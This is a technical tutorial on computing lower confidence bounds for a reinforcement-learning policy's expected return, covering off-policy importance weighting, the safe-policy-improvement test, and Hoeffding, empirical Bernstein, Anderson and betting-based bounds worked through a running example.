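# Lower confidence bounds on a policy's return: concentration inequalities, the normal approximation and the bootstrap

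## What is a lower confidence bound on a policy's return?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make sequences of decisions from the rewards they bring. The program's policy is the rule it uses to decide, and the usual measure of a policy is its average total reward, or return. An engineer cannot observe the true average because it is defined over infinitely many runs, and only a finite number are available, often from a different policy. A lower confidence bound is a number computed from those runs by a procedure that keeps it at or below the true average in at least a chosen share of possible data sets, commonly 95%. It is the lower end of a one-sided confidence interval.

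### Policies, returns and expected return

One example is a website that chooses which advertisements to show. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses a simulator trained on real visits to the website of a Fortune 50 company. At each step, the program receives 31 numbers that summarise what the site knows about a visitor. It then shows an advertisement from one of two classes and earns a reward of 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise. Each run lasts twenty steps.

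The policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. It might show the first class with probability 0.7 to one kind of visitor and 0.2 to another. A trajectory is one complete run of states, actions and rewards. Its return is the sum of the rewards. In many problems, a discount factor γ shrinks each reward more the later it arrives. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) keep γ below 1 in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* so that the sum stays finite even when a run never ends. In the advertising problem, runs do end and γ = 1.

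Most of the work on confidence bounds rescales the return to lie between 0 and 1:

G = (sum of rewards − lowest possible sum) / (highest possible sum − lowest possible sum)

A visitor who clicks once in twenty steps contributes a return of 1/20, or 0.05. The expected return J(π) is the average of G over infinitely many trajectories under π. This fixed number is the quantity to bound.

In this example, a sample average can be far from J(π). When the program picks each class with probability 0.5, about 0.38% of the steps bring a click, so J(π) is about 0.0038. If clicks were independent of one another, about 93 trajectories in 100 would contain no clicks, and a sample of thirty visitors would contain none about one time in ten. The sample average would then be zero even though the policy does earn clicks.

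### Two sources for the sample

Every method for computing a bound starts from n numbers X₁, …, Xₙ. In the simplest case the engineer runs π itself n times, and Xᵢ is the return of the i-th trajectory. The Xᵢ are then independent, lie between 0 and 1, and have expected value J(π).

That requires putting the policy to use before anyone knows how good it is. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, point to clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education, where patients, users and students are part of the environment and good simulators are hard to build. What usually exists in such settings is a log from the policy already in operation. This is the behaviour policy, here written β; the policy whose expected return is in question is the evaluation policy, π. Importance weighting makes the log usable. Write τ for a trajectory, and multiply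 and divide by its probability under β:

J(π) = Σ Pr(τ | π) · G(τ) = Σ Pr(τ | β) · [Pr(τ | π) / Pr(τ | β)] · G(τ)

= the expected value of w(τ) · G(τ) when β produces the trajectories, with w(τ) = Pr(τ | π) / Pr(τ | β)

The ratio w is the importance weight, and w · G is the importance-weighted return. It looks as if w required a model of how visitors behave, but it doesn't. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's own probabilities, and the environment's part is the same above and below the line. It cancels, which leaves

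w(τ) = [π(a₁ | s₁) / β(a₁ | s₁)] × [π(a₂ | s₂) / β(a₂ | s₂)] × … ,

one factor for each action a in state s. The engineer needs only the probabilities with which the two policies choose.

The derivation requires β to give some probability to every action that π might take, a condition Jiang and Xie call coverage. Otherwise the log has no data on part of what π does. Thomas (2015), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a dissertation that develops much of this subject, proves that without coverage, the importance-weighted return has an expected value of at most J(π) if returns are non-negative. A lower bound on that expected value is therefore still a lower bound on J(π).

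In a simple example, each visitor sees one advertisement, A or B, and a click gives a return of 1.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the behaviour policy β | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability under the evaluation policy π | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Importance weight | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Chance of a click | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The true values are J(β) = 0.06 and J(π) = 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.092. Suppose β shows each advertisement to 500 of 1,000 visitors, and 50 click on A and 10 on B. The plain average is 0.06, which estimates J(β). The importance-weighted average is (50 × 1.8 + 10 × 0.2) / 1,000 = 0.092, which equals J(π) even though π has never been run.

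The numbers come out so neatly because the split was even. Suppose instead that chance gives A to 550 visitors and B to 450, with 55 and 9 clicks. The importance-weighted average is now 0.101, which is too high, because A has the larger weight and turned up too often. The weights add up to 1,080 where one would expect 1,000. Weighted importance sampling corrects for this by dividing by the sum of the weights:

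weighted estimate = (w₁G₁ + … + wₙGₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

This gives 100.8 / 1,080, or about 0.093. The estimate always lies between 0 and 1 and usually varies much less than the ordinary one, but it is biased. With a single trajectory, the weight cancels and only the return under β remains, so the estimate has expected value J(β), as Brunskill (2019) points out in *Lecture 15*. In the example, that would be 0.06 instead of 0.092. The bias fades as n grows. The weighted form also yields one number for the whole data set instead of n separate unbiased numbers Xᵢ. Proofs that rely on such Xᵢ therefore do not cover it, and Thomas treats any bound built on it as approximate.

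A third variant, per-decision importance sampling, multiplies each reward only by the ratios of the actions up to that reward, because later actions cannot affect it. It remains unbiased and often varies less than the ordinary form.

Importance-weighted returns are unbiased, meaning that they equal J(π) on average, but a single one can be far from J(π). Thomas ran a policy that moves at random on a four-by-four grid for 500,000 trajectories and used them to evaluate a better policy. The random policy had an expected return of 0.836 and the better one 0.900. The importance-weighted returns averaged 0.900, correct to three decimals, but about 70% of them were close to zero, and rare large values raised the average. With few trajectories, the estimate is therefore usually too low and occasionally far too high. The weights multiply from step to step, so a weight of 1.8, as in the advertising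 example, could grow to more than 100,000 over twenty decisions.

### What the confidence level means

The survey *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that many applications need a measure of uncertainty as well as an estimate of J(π). A lower confidence bound provides one for the possibility that the true return is lower than the estimate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls such a bound a safety certificate, as distinct from a symmetric standard error.

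Fix a policy π and a tolerated error probability δ, say 0.05. A procedure that turns a data set D into a number L(D) gives a lower confidence bound at level 1 − δ if

Pr( L(D) ≤ J(π) ) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability is over data sets. Thomas notes that π and δ are fixed, while the trajectories are random, and L is random because it depends on them. J(π) is unknown but fixed. If 1,000 engineers each collected a new data set of the same size and used the same procedure to compute a 95% lower confidence bound, on average no more than 50 of their 1,000 values of L would be above J(π).

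Suppose one of the engineers reports L = 0.8. The engineer can say that 0.8 is a 95% confidence lower bound on the policy's expected return, J(π), but not that J(π) is at least 0.8 with probability 0.95. Once the data are in, the statement 0.8 ≤ J(π) is either true or false, and nothing random remains in it. Thomas repeatedly met the probability reading when presenting the method, and rejects it. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) quotes Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals in the 1930s, on whether such a reading is valid for a sample already drawn. He replied that "the answer is obviously in the negative". Assigning a probability to J(π) itself requires a prior distribution over its possible values, and the result is then a Bayesian credible interval, as *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*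 explains. The same guide adds that the 95% confidence level holds only if all the assumptions behind the calculation are correct.

People with statistical training also misread the confidence level. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews a survey in which 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a 95% interval. About 2% recognised all six as false, and experience made almost no difference. Other researchers have criticised that questionnaire, so the 2% may understate how many people understand confidence intervals. But in two later Chinese studies with 1,841 participants in total, roughly nine in ten accepted at least one false statement.

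A procedure can be valid at the 95% level even if a particular bound it reports is clearly wrong or uninformative. For example, a procedure could ignore the data, roll a twenty-sided die, and report L = 1 if the die shows 20 and L = 0 otherwise. For any policy with J(π) below 1, it errs exactly 5% of the time, so it is a valid 95% lower bound. But someone who knows the procedure and sees L = 1 can be sure the bound is wrong unless the policy is perfect, and they learn nothing from L = 0. Morey and colleagues use a similar "trivial interval", which is either the whole number line or empty depending on which of two observations is larger.

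Returns lie between 0 and 1, so we could skip the die and always report 0. This bound is never wrong, for any δ and any number of trajectories, but it doesn't help us choose a policy.

### Exact and approximate, tight and loose

A useful bound has to be tight, meaning that it lies only a little below J(π). Tightness has to be weighed against the error rate, which is the actual fraction of data sets for which L exceeds J(π).

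An exact bound comes with a proof that its error rate is at most δ at every sample size. The actual error rate may be far below δ, even zero, which is often a sign that the bound is looser than it needs to be. An approximate bound has an error rate that only approaches δ as the sample grows. At any particular sample size, it may be above or below δ, and the user usually doesn't know which. Thomas argues that approximate bounds are still worth using because they become tight with much less data. They do so by adding assumptions that may be false, such as that the sample average follows a normal distribution. Exact bounds also rely on assumptions, such as independent trajectories and an environment that does not change between runs, but they don't need these additional ones.

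Measuring an error rate requires knowing J(π), so researchers do it in simulation. They run the policy many times to estimate J(π) precisely (100,000 trajectories in Thomas's grid experiments). Then they generate many smaller data sets, compute L on each, and count how often L exceeds J(π). A bound that is too high by 0.001 counts the same as one that is too high by 0.3, and the always-zero bound has an error rate of zero, so an error rate is hard to interpret without the typical size of L.

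### One sample for all three methods

A small data set is enough to compare the methods by hand. A candidate policy, the new policy being tested, has run 100 times. Its returns lie between 0 and 1, with mean 0.60 and standard deviation 0.20. The baseline J₀, the expected return that a new policy must reach, is 0.55, and δ is 0.05. The returns come from the candidate itself, so every importance weight is 1. A safety test accepts the candidate only if L is at least J₀, so the decision depends on whether a method's L is more than 0.05 below the sample mean.

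A concentration inequality gives an exact bound, meaning one that holds at the stated confidence level for every distribution of returns within the known limits. The normal approximation assumes the sample mean is normally distributed and subtracts a multiple of its estimated standard error, with the multiple taken from Student's t distribution. The bootstrap draws thousands of new samples, with replacement, from the 100 returns and uses the spread of their means to set the bound.

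## Why does a safe learner need a lower bound and not a point estimate?

A learner that replaces a working policy may end up with a worse one. The simplest rule is to switch whenever the new policy's average return in the sample is at least the baseline. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses a lower confidence bound instead of the average.

### The safety test

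The user chooses the baseline J₀ and the tolerated error probability δ. The algorithm picks one candidate policy πc, computes L from trajectories that played no part in the choice, and applies this rule:

return πc if L ≥ J₀; otherwise return "no solution found".

In the second case the current policy stays in use, and the learner can try again when more data have come in.

The rule limits the chance of a harmful switch. Suppose the candidate is worse than the baseline, so J(πc) < J₀. If the test accepts it anyway, then L ≥ J₀ > J(πc), which means that the bound has come out above the true expected return. A valid bound does so in at most a fraction δ of data sets. Therefore

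if J(πc) < J₀, then Pr(accept) = Pr(L ≥ J₀) ≤ Pr(L > J(πc)) ≤ δ.

Nothing in this argument depends on how the learner found the candidate or how bad the candidate is.

Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm safe if it has at most a δ probability of returning a policy whose expected return is below J₀, assuming only that the environment follows fixed probabilistic rules. They call it semi-safe if this guarantee also needs an assumption that is false but reasonable. An algorithm that tests policies with an exact lower bound is therefore safe, while an approximate bound makes it semi-safe. This distinction can matter less when the environment changes. Companies often retrain their advertising policies every day because visitors' behaviour keeps changing, so the assumption of fixed rules is also false. It may cause more error than assuming, say, that the sample mean is normally distributed.

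The safe learner's decision is a one-sided hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the candidate is no better than the baseline, and the test rejects it when the lower bound L is high enough. In *Beyond Binary Success*, Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) describe the two possible errors for robot policies. A type 1 error is reporting that the new policy is better when it isn't, and a type 2 error is failing to notice that it is better. Following Neyman and Pearson, they treat the limit on type 1 errors as a hard constraint, and only then try to reduce type 2 errors and the number of trials.

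### What a point estimate does instead

The sample of 100 returns introduced earlier had a standard deviation of 0.20, so the standard error of its mean is 0.20/√100 = 0.02. With J₀ = 0.55, the point-estimate rule accepts any candidate whose sample mean reaches 0.55. A safety test based on the normal approximation subtracts about 0.033 first, so it requires a sample mean of about 0.583. The chance of acceptance then depends on the candidate's true expected return:

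| True J(πc) | Accepted on the point estimate | Accepted on the lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.530 | 16% | 0.4% |
| 0.549 | 48% | 4% |
| 0.570 | 84% | 25% |
| 0.600 | 99% | 80% |

The point-estimate rule accepts the policy at 0.549 nearly half the time. More data help with this policy. With 10,000 trajectories, the standard error is 0.002 and the policy passes 31% of the time. But a policy at 0.5499 then passes 48% of the time. At every sample size, policies just below the baseline pass nearly half the time, whereas a valid 95% lower bound lets each of them pass at most 5% of the time.

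Learners usually compare many policies and keep the one with the highest estimate, which makes matters worse. Suppose 20 policies all have a true expected return of 0.55, and the learner has an independent estimate of each with standard error 0.02. The highest of 20 normal values lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above their common mean, so the best estimate averages

0.55 + 1.87 × 0.02 ≈ 0.587.

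The winner's estimate is 0.037 above the baseline, but its true return is no higher. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest one is probably highest because its error happened to be positive. If all 20 policies had a true return of 0.54, at least one would still pass the point-estimate rule 99.9% of the time. Estimates computed from the same log tend to have correlated errors, which weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. The winner would also pass with a lower bound computed from the same data, since 0.587 − 0.033 = 0.554, which is still above the baseline. The safety test therefore uses trajectories that the learner did not use to choose the candidate.

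Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, likewise warn that some policies look better only because of statistical noise. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, measured how often this happens with AI agents that rewrite their own prompts, memory and workflows. They ran 30 rounds of proposed changes with two language models on three question-answering and programming benchmarks. A greedy rule accepted every change that scored higher on the validation sample. On average, 45.59% of the changes it accepted brought no improvement, compared with 2.78% for TRUST, the statistical test that Gao and colleagues propose.

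The greedy rule's mistakes did less harm to the final results than their number suggests. Averaged over the six combinations of model and benchmark, the agents gained 23.6 percentage points under the greedy rule and 24.8 under TRUST, and the greedy rule finished ahead in two of the six. Later rounds presumably made up for some of the bad changes. But performance fell further along the way under the greedy rule, where the largest drop from an earlier peak averaged about 5 points, compared with 0.05 under TRUST.

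Gao and colleagues report the share of bad changes among the accepted ones, which is a different quantity from δ. Suppose an engineer tests 100 candidates, of which 90 are truly at 0.549 and 10 at 0.60. According to the table, the safety test accepts about 4 of the 90 and 8 of the 10, so a third of the accepted policies are worse than the baseline even though each passed a 5% test. With point estimates, the share would be about four fifths. The two quantities are easy to confuse. Snyder and colleagues state their main theorem as a limit on the probability that an accepted policy is no better, but their argument limits only the probability of accepting a policy that is no better.

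### Good policies refused

The table also shows that the safety test rejects a policy with a return of 0.57 three times out of four, even though that policy is better than the baseline. Nothing limits how often this second error can occur. For example, a lower bound that is always 0 would reject every good policy.

A refusal means only that L is below J₀. The policy may be bad, but the cause could also be a small sample, highly variable returns or a loose bound. If the candidate in the running example had run 10 times instead of 100, with the same mean of 0.60 and the same standard deviation, the normal approximation would give L ≈ 0.484 and the test would refuse it. Concluding that a policy is worse than the baseline requires an upper confidence bound below J₀.

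Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) give an example from image recognition in *Statistical Gödel Machines*. Their system changes a neural network's training and keeps the result only if a statistical test on fresh draws of images confirms an improvement. The first change raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points in the confirmation test, and the system adopted it. A second change had looked 0.43 points better on the images used to select it. But in 25,000 confirmation draws, only the new network was right on 401 and only the old one on 405, so the system kept the old one. In a final check on 12,804 other images, the rejected network was 77.39% accurate and the old one 77.35%. Wu and colleagues write that the run "does not establish that the second candidate is harmful", and the final check suggests that the two were about equally good.

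Sometimes a comparison stays undecided because of how the trials are scored. In trials of five household and workshop tasks, with 50 trials per policy and task, Snyder and colleagues tested whether a robot policy with broad pretraining beat one trained from scratch on the single task. When they reanalysed the trials counting only complete successes, three of the five tasks stayed undecided under all four tests they tried. When they gave partial credit for completed steps in the same trials, two of those three comparisons were decided in favour of the pretrained policy, after 29 and 36 trials per policy with their own test. Average partial credit differs from the success rate, so this does not prove that the pretrained policy succeeds more often. But it would have been a mistake to read the undecided tests as evidence against that policy.

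### When the baseline is itself uncertain

So far we have treated J₀ as known. In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues set it to an estimate of the initial policy's performance. That does little harm if the current policy has been running for years. But suppose it too has run only 100 times, with a mean return of 0.55 and a standard error of 0.02. Its true expected return could easily be 0.58, in which case a candidate with a true expected return of 0.56 could pass the test and still be worse than the current policy. The guarantee would still hold, because it only covers whether the candidate's expected return is above 0.55.

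Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, deal with this by bounding both policies. In a contextual bandit each trajectory is a single decision: a search engine receives a query, shows a ranked list and observes the clicks. Their Safe Exploration Algorithm (SEA) starts with the existing ranking policy, learns a new one from the log, and switches when

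L(new policy) ≥ U(current policy),

where U is an upper confidence bound. If both bounds hold, then J(new) ≥ L(new) ≥ U(current) ≥ J(current), and the switch cannot be harmful. Each bound fails with probability at most δ, so at any given moment, SEA avoids a harmful switch with probability at least 1 − 2δ. With δ = 0.05, that is 90%. The proof treats the new policy as fixed in advance, although SEA trains it on the same log that it uses for the bounds, a complication that needs separate treatment.

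The actual protection is stronger than 90%. Suppose each policy has its own independent sample with standard error 0.02. Under the normal approximation, SEA's rule requires the new policy's mean to exceed the current policy's by at least 2 × 0.033 = 0.066. If the two policies were equally good, this would happen only about 1% of the time, because one sample would have to overestimate the return and the other underestimate it. Jagerman and colleagues saw no harmful switch in any of their runs and call their guarantee "fairly loose".

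A bound on the difference J(new) − J(current) is less conservative. The standard error of the difference between the two independent means is √2 × 0.02 ≈ 0.028, so a 95% lower bound on the difference is above zero once the new policy's mean exceeds the current one's by about 0.047. If the engineer can run both policies on the same cases, as Wu and colleagues do with images, subtracting the scores case by case and bounding the mean difference is better still. A hard case usually lowers both scores, and the subtraction removes that shared variation. This works for images or simulated robots, but not for a website visitor who sees only one advertisement.

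The difference also lets the user state how much loss is tolerable. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) describes a search for policies that let a team of robots work with less communication. In each test scenario, a candidate scores 1 if it succeeds where a reference policy with full information fails, −1 in the opposite case and 0 if both have the same outcome. The search accepts a candidate if the lower bound on its mean score is at least −0.05, because a success rate up to five percentage points lower is acceptable in exchange for less communication.

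### The expected-value objection

A decision-maker who maximises expected value has no obvious use for δ. They start with a prior over J(πc), update it on the data and adopt the candidate whenever the posterior mean is above J₀. The spread of the posterior is irrelevant as long as the return measures everything that matters. Suppose the 100 returns had averaged 0.57 and the prior carried little information. The posterior mean would be about 0.57, so adopting the candidate would raise the expected return by about 0.02 per trajectory. The candidate would still fail the safety test, because L would be 0.537, which is below J₀.

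*Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) makes a related objection to hypothesis tests, that they control the probabilities of errors but ignore the size of the errors. In an example by the economist Charles Manski, retold in *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019), patients live one year on average with the standard treatment, and a new treatment either shortens that to a third of a year or lengthens it by four years. A conventional test wrongly adopts the new treatment with probability 0.05 and wrongly rejects it with probability 0.20. Its expected loss, or regret, is 0.05 × 2/3 = 1/30 of a year if the new treatment is worse, and 0.20 × 4 = 4/5 of a year if it is better. Swapping the two error probabilities changes these regrets to 2/15 and 1/5 of a year, so the largest possible regret falls from 4/5 to 1/5 of a year.

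One response is to choose the rule with the smallest maximum regret. According to *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026), choosing the treatment with the higher average in the trial comes close to this rule in common settings. This is again the point-estimate rule, but without a prior.

*Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) reports a calculation by Aleksey Tetenov for normally distributed estimates. A one-sided test at the 5% level minimises the largest regret if a loss from wrong adoption counts about 102 times as much as an equal loss from wrong refusal. At the 1% level, the factor is about 970. If the two losses count equally, the best rule is to go by the point estimate.

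In the running example, the 5% test's largest expected loss from wrong refusal is about 0.0167, at a true return of about 0.579. This is about 102 times its largest expected loss from wrong adoption, which is about 0.00016, at a true return of about 0.542. For the point-estimate rule, both losses are about 0.0034. The strongest point in favour of that rule is that the policies that pass it nearly half the time do almost no damage.

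Jagerman and colleagues also found some evidence that point estimates can be enough. They tested a version of SEA that compares the two point estimates and ignores the confidence bounds. It never performed worse than the baseline in their experiments, and it often switched to the learned policy earlier than SEA did. In a task of sorting news stories into categories with noise-free rewards, it had given about 322,000 more correct answers than the baseline after a million rounds, compared with 282,000 for SEA. On two of the three document-ranking data sets, SEA never switched when clicks were almost random. However, Jagerman and colleagues deliberately made the baselines weak by training them on 1% of the data or less. Few learned policies are therefore likely to have performed about as well as the baseline, which is when point estimates go wrong most often.

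The objection does not justify the greedy rule, because a posterior mean differs from a raw average. If most candidates are about as good as the baseline under the prior, the posterior mean moves the winner's 0.587 back towards 0.55, which corrects for the selection. This correction works well only if the prior is roughly right.

The main reply is that many losses are lopsided. The current policy is known to be tolerable, while a bad replacement may injure patients or drive customers away permanently. Wu and colleagues point out that restoring an earlier version of a system does not recover the resources already spent. An expected-value maximiser can account for this by giving such losses more weight, so the dispute is about whether J measures everything at stake. Lopsided losses are also a reason to choose δ from the losses and not from habit. Under Tetenov's model, a tenfold weight on wrong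 adoption corresponds to δ of about 0.2. A hundredfold weight seems reasonable for a drug-dosing policy but hard to defend for an advertising policy that the company can withdraw the next day.

A posterior mean is also convincing only to people who accept the prior. *Certified Decisions* (2025) studies an analyst who recommends an action to a decision-maker who is unwilling to commit to one set of probabilities. The analyst attaches a certificate that either the loss is below a stated amount or an event with probability at most α has occurred. The decision-maker can use this certificate without sharing the analyst's prior, and a lower confidence bound on a policy's return has the same form.

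Others question whether a new treatment must be adopted fully or not at all. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2022), in *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret*, argue that average regret can lead to poor choices because it is not sensitive enough to sampling uncertainty. When they average squared regret instead, the best rule gives the new treatment to a fraction of the population, and the fraction grows with the strength of the evidence. A website could likewise apply a new policy to a fraction of its visitors.

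### Language models and business agents

Chatbot developers face one such lopsided choice, between an unhelpful answer and a harmful one. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) apply the safety test to language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. They train a cost model on human judgements of which of two answers is more harmful. Then they train the language model to be helpful while keeping its predicted cost low, and test it on prompts held back from training. Because low cost is good, the test uses an upper bound. It returns the model if the 1 − δ upper confidence bound on its expected cost is at or below a threshold, and "no solution found" otherwise. In that case, the developer might go back to the base model.

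In 30 trials with δ = 0.1, the procedure never returned an unsafe model. This is consistent with the guarantee but isn't strong evidence for it, because a procedure that failed exactly 10% of the time would have about a 4% chance of no failures in 30 independent trials. Every candidate passed the test, so the trials didn't show the procedure rejecting an unsafe model. The bound uses Student's t, so the method is what Thomas and colleagues call semi-safe. It also relies on users' prompts resembling the test prompts, and it limits the cost model's score, which may differ from actual harm.

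*READY or Not* (2026) uses a similar rule to decide whether a company can deploy an AI agent. The agent handles the cases in which its confidence score is high enough and passes the rest to reviewers. It qualifies if the 95% lower bound on the combined success rate of the agent and reviewers reaches the required level. On a clinical benchmark with 375 held-out cases, the paper calculates an exact bound on the agent's own success rate but assumes a success rate for the reviewers. If the assumed rate is too high, the agent can qualify even though the combined success rate is below the required level.

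## How do concentration inequalities give a guaranteed bound?

A concentration inequality limits the probability that a sample mean is far from the true mean. For a chosen δ, it gives a margin such that the sample mean exceeds the true mean by more than that margin in at most a fraction δ of data sets. Subtracting the margin from the sample mean gives a lower confidence bound.

In this section, J means J(π), and X̄ is the mean of the independent returns X₁, …, Xₙ. The largest possible return is b, which is 1 for rescaled returns. Importance weights can make b very large, which is a separate problem.

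### Hoeffding's bound

Wassily Hoeffding published the best-known inequality of this kind in 1963. His proof has four steps and uses a method named after Herman Chernoff. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) also start from this method to derive their bounds in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*.

The first step bounds an exponential moment. For any λ > 0,

E[exp(λ(X − J))] ≤ exp(λ²b²/8).

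To see why, take the logarithm of the left side as a function of λ. At λ = 0, its value and slope are both zero. Its second derivative is the variance of a reweighted version of X, which still lies between 0 and b. The variance of such a variable is at most b²/4, which occurs when the variable is 0 half the time and b half the time. Integrating this bound twice from 0 shows that the logarithm is at most λ²b²/8.

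The second step uses independence. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and the expected value of a product of independent factors is the product of their expected values. Therefore

E[exp(λn(X̄ − J))] ≤ exp(nλ²b²/8).

The third step is Markov's inequality. A non-negative quantity with average M can reach a value c in at most a fraction M/c of cases, since otherwise those cases alone would raise the average above M. With c = exp(λnt), this gives

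Pr(X̄ − J ≥ t) ≤ exp(nλ²b²/8 − nλt).

This holds for every positive λ, so the last step chooses the λ that makes the right side smallest. That is λ = 4t/b², and the limit becomes exp(−2nt²/b²). Setting it equal to δ and solving for t gives the margin, and so

L = X̄ − b √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

The running example has 100 returns, a mean of 0.60 and δ = 0.05, so the margin is √(2.996/200) ≈ 0.122 and L is about 0.478. This is below the baseline of 0.55, so the candidate fails the safety test. With the same mean, it would need at least 600 returns to pass.

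The margin is about 3.7 times as large as the 0.033 that the normal approximation subtracts. A factor of 2.5 comes from the first step, which assumes the largest possible standard deviation, 0.5, when the sample's is 0.20. The remaining factor of about 1.5 comes from Markov's inequality, whose bound on the tail probability is looser than the normal distribution's actual tail probability.

### Adding the sample variance

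Hoeffding's bound uses only the sample mean. In 2009, Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil published a bound that also uses the sample variance V, known as an empirical Bernstein bound:

L = X̄ − √(2V ln(2/δ) / n) − 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

The first subtracted term accounts for the ordinary fluctuation of the sample mean, and it is small when the returns vary little. The second accounts for rare values that the sample may have missed. Suppose a policy returns 0.6 in 99% of runs and 0 in the rest, so that J = 0.594. In about 37% of samples of 100 runs, every return is 0.6. The sample variance is then zero, and without the second term L would be 0.6, which is above J. With it, L is about 0.513.

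The logarithm contains 2/δ instead of 1/δ because the bound is derived in two steps, each of which can fail with probability up to δ/2. As Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller (2021) explain in *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples*, Maurer and Pontil first bound the true variance from the sample and then put that bound into an older inequality that requires a known variance.

For the running example, the bounds are:

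| | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding's margin | 0.122 | 0.039 |
| Empirical Bernstein, variance term | 0.054 | 0.017 |
| Empirical Bernstein, range term | 0.087 | 0.009 |
| L from Hoeffding | 0.478 | 0.561 |
| L from empirical Bernstein | 0.459 | 0.574 |

The order reverses because the range term shrinks as 1/n and Hoeffding's margin only as 1/√n, so ten times as much data divides the range term by ten but Hoeffding's margin by only about three. At n = 100, the range term makes up more than half of what empirical Bernstein subtracts. At n = 1,000, the variance term is the larger of the two, and it is less than half of Hoeffding's margin because the standard deviation is 0.20 rather than 0.5. The two bounds are equal at about 160 trajectories. With this mean and spread, empirical Bernstein reaches the baseline at about 390 trajectories, compared with 600 for Hoeffding.

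At δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's bound is tighter than empirical Bernstein at every sample size if the standard deviation is above about 0.45, because empirical Bernstein's variance term alone is then larger than Hoeffding's margin. A policy that either succeeds or fails completely, each about half the time, has a standard deviation this high.

### Using the whole distribution

T. W. Anderson's bound of 1969 uses every return and not just their mean and variance. Sort the returns so that z₁ ≤ z₂ ≤ … ≤ zₙ, and set z₀ = 0. The empirical distribution function gives, for each value x, the share of returns at or below x. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, with a constant that Pascal Massart proved in 1990, the true distribution function is nowhere more than

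ε = √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

above the empirical one, with probability at least 1 − δ. (This form requires δ to be at most 0.5.) Among the distributions that satisfy this condition, the one with the lowest mean takes a probability of ε away from the largest returns and puts it at zero. Its mean is the lower bound:

L = zₙ − Σ (zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ) · min{1, i/n + ε}, summed over i = 0, …, n − 1.

Thomas and colleagues use a slightly larger ε, with 2/δ in the logarithm.

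At n = 100, ε is 0.122, so Anderson's bound treats roughly the highest 12 returns as zeros. Since no return can be above 1, this lowers the average by at most 0.122. Hoeffding's margin is also 0.122, so Anderson's bound is never looser than Hoeffding's.

Anderson's bound depends on more than the mean and standard deviation. If the returns in the running example follow a beta distribution, here a smooth hump leaning slightly towards 1, L is about 0.490 at n = 100 and 0.563 at n = 1,000. This is tighter than both earlier bounds at n = 100, but looser than empirical Bernstein at n = 1,000. Anderson's bound always removes returns from the top of the sample, where they are close to 1, so it benefits little from a small variance. Phan and colleagues report that it is usually much tighter than empirical Bernstein unless the variance is tiny compared with the range and the sample is large enough.

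Anderson's bound also requires all the returns to come from one distribution. If a return X has a continuous distribution function F, then F(X) is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The largest gap between the empirical and true distribution functions therefore has the same distribution for every such F, so a single ε works for all of them. If two behaviour policies produced the log, the importance-weighted returns still share the expected value J but come from two different distributions, so the argument no longer applies. Hoeffding's bound and Maurer and Pontil's bound need only independent returns with a common mean and known limits.

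Hoeffding's bound can also use a separate limit for each return, whereas empirical Bernstein uses one limit for all. Thomas gives the example of 100 returns, of which one can reach 100 and the other 99 can reach only 0.1. At δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's margin is about 1.2 and empirical Bernstein's range term is about 8.7. (Thomas gives 0.01 for Hoeffding's margin because of an extra division by n.) Both values are too large to give a useful bound on a J between 0 and 1, but the one loose limit increases empirical Bernstein's margin more.

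### Betting against a value of J

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas obtain much tighter bounds by imagining a gambler. Take a possible value m for J. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the returns will average more than m. Before each return, the gambler chooses a stake λᵢ between 0 and 1/m, which may depend on earlier returns. The return then multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + λᵢ(Xᵢ − m), so that after n returns it is

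Kₙ(m) = [1 + λ₁(X₁ − m)] × [1 + λ₂(X₂ − m)] × … × [1 + λₙ(Xₙ − m)].

The upper limit on the stake keeps the wealth from becoming negative, even after a return of 0.

If J = m, each factor has an expected value of 1 whatever the stake, so no betting strategy can raise the expected wealth above its starting value. By Markov's inequality, the wealth then reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. Wealth that high is therefore good evidence that J is not m.

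The procedure plays this game for every m and rejects each m for which the wealth reaches 1/δ, which is 20 at the 95% level. L is the lowest m that remains. L can exceed J only if the procedure has rejected J, which happens in at most a fraction δ of data sets. The guarantee holds even if an engineer repeats the test after every new return.

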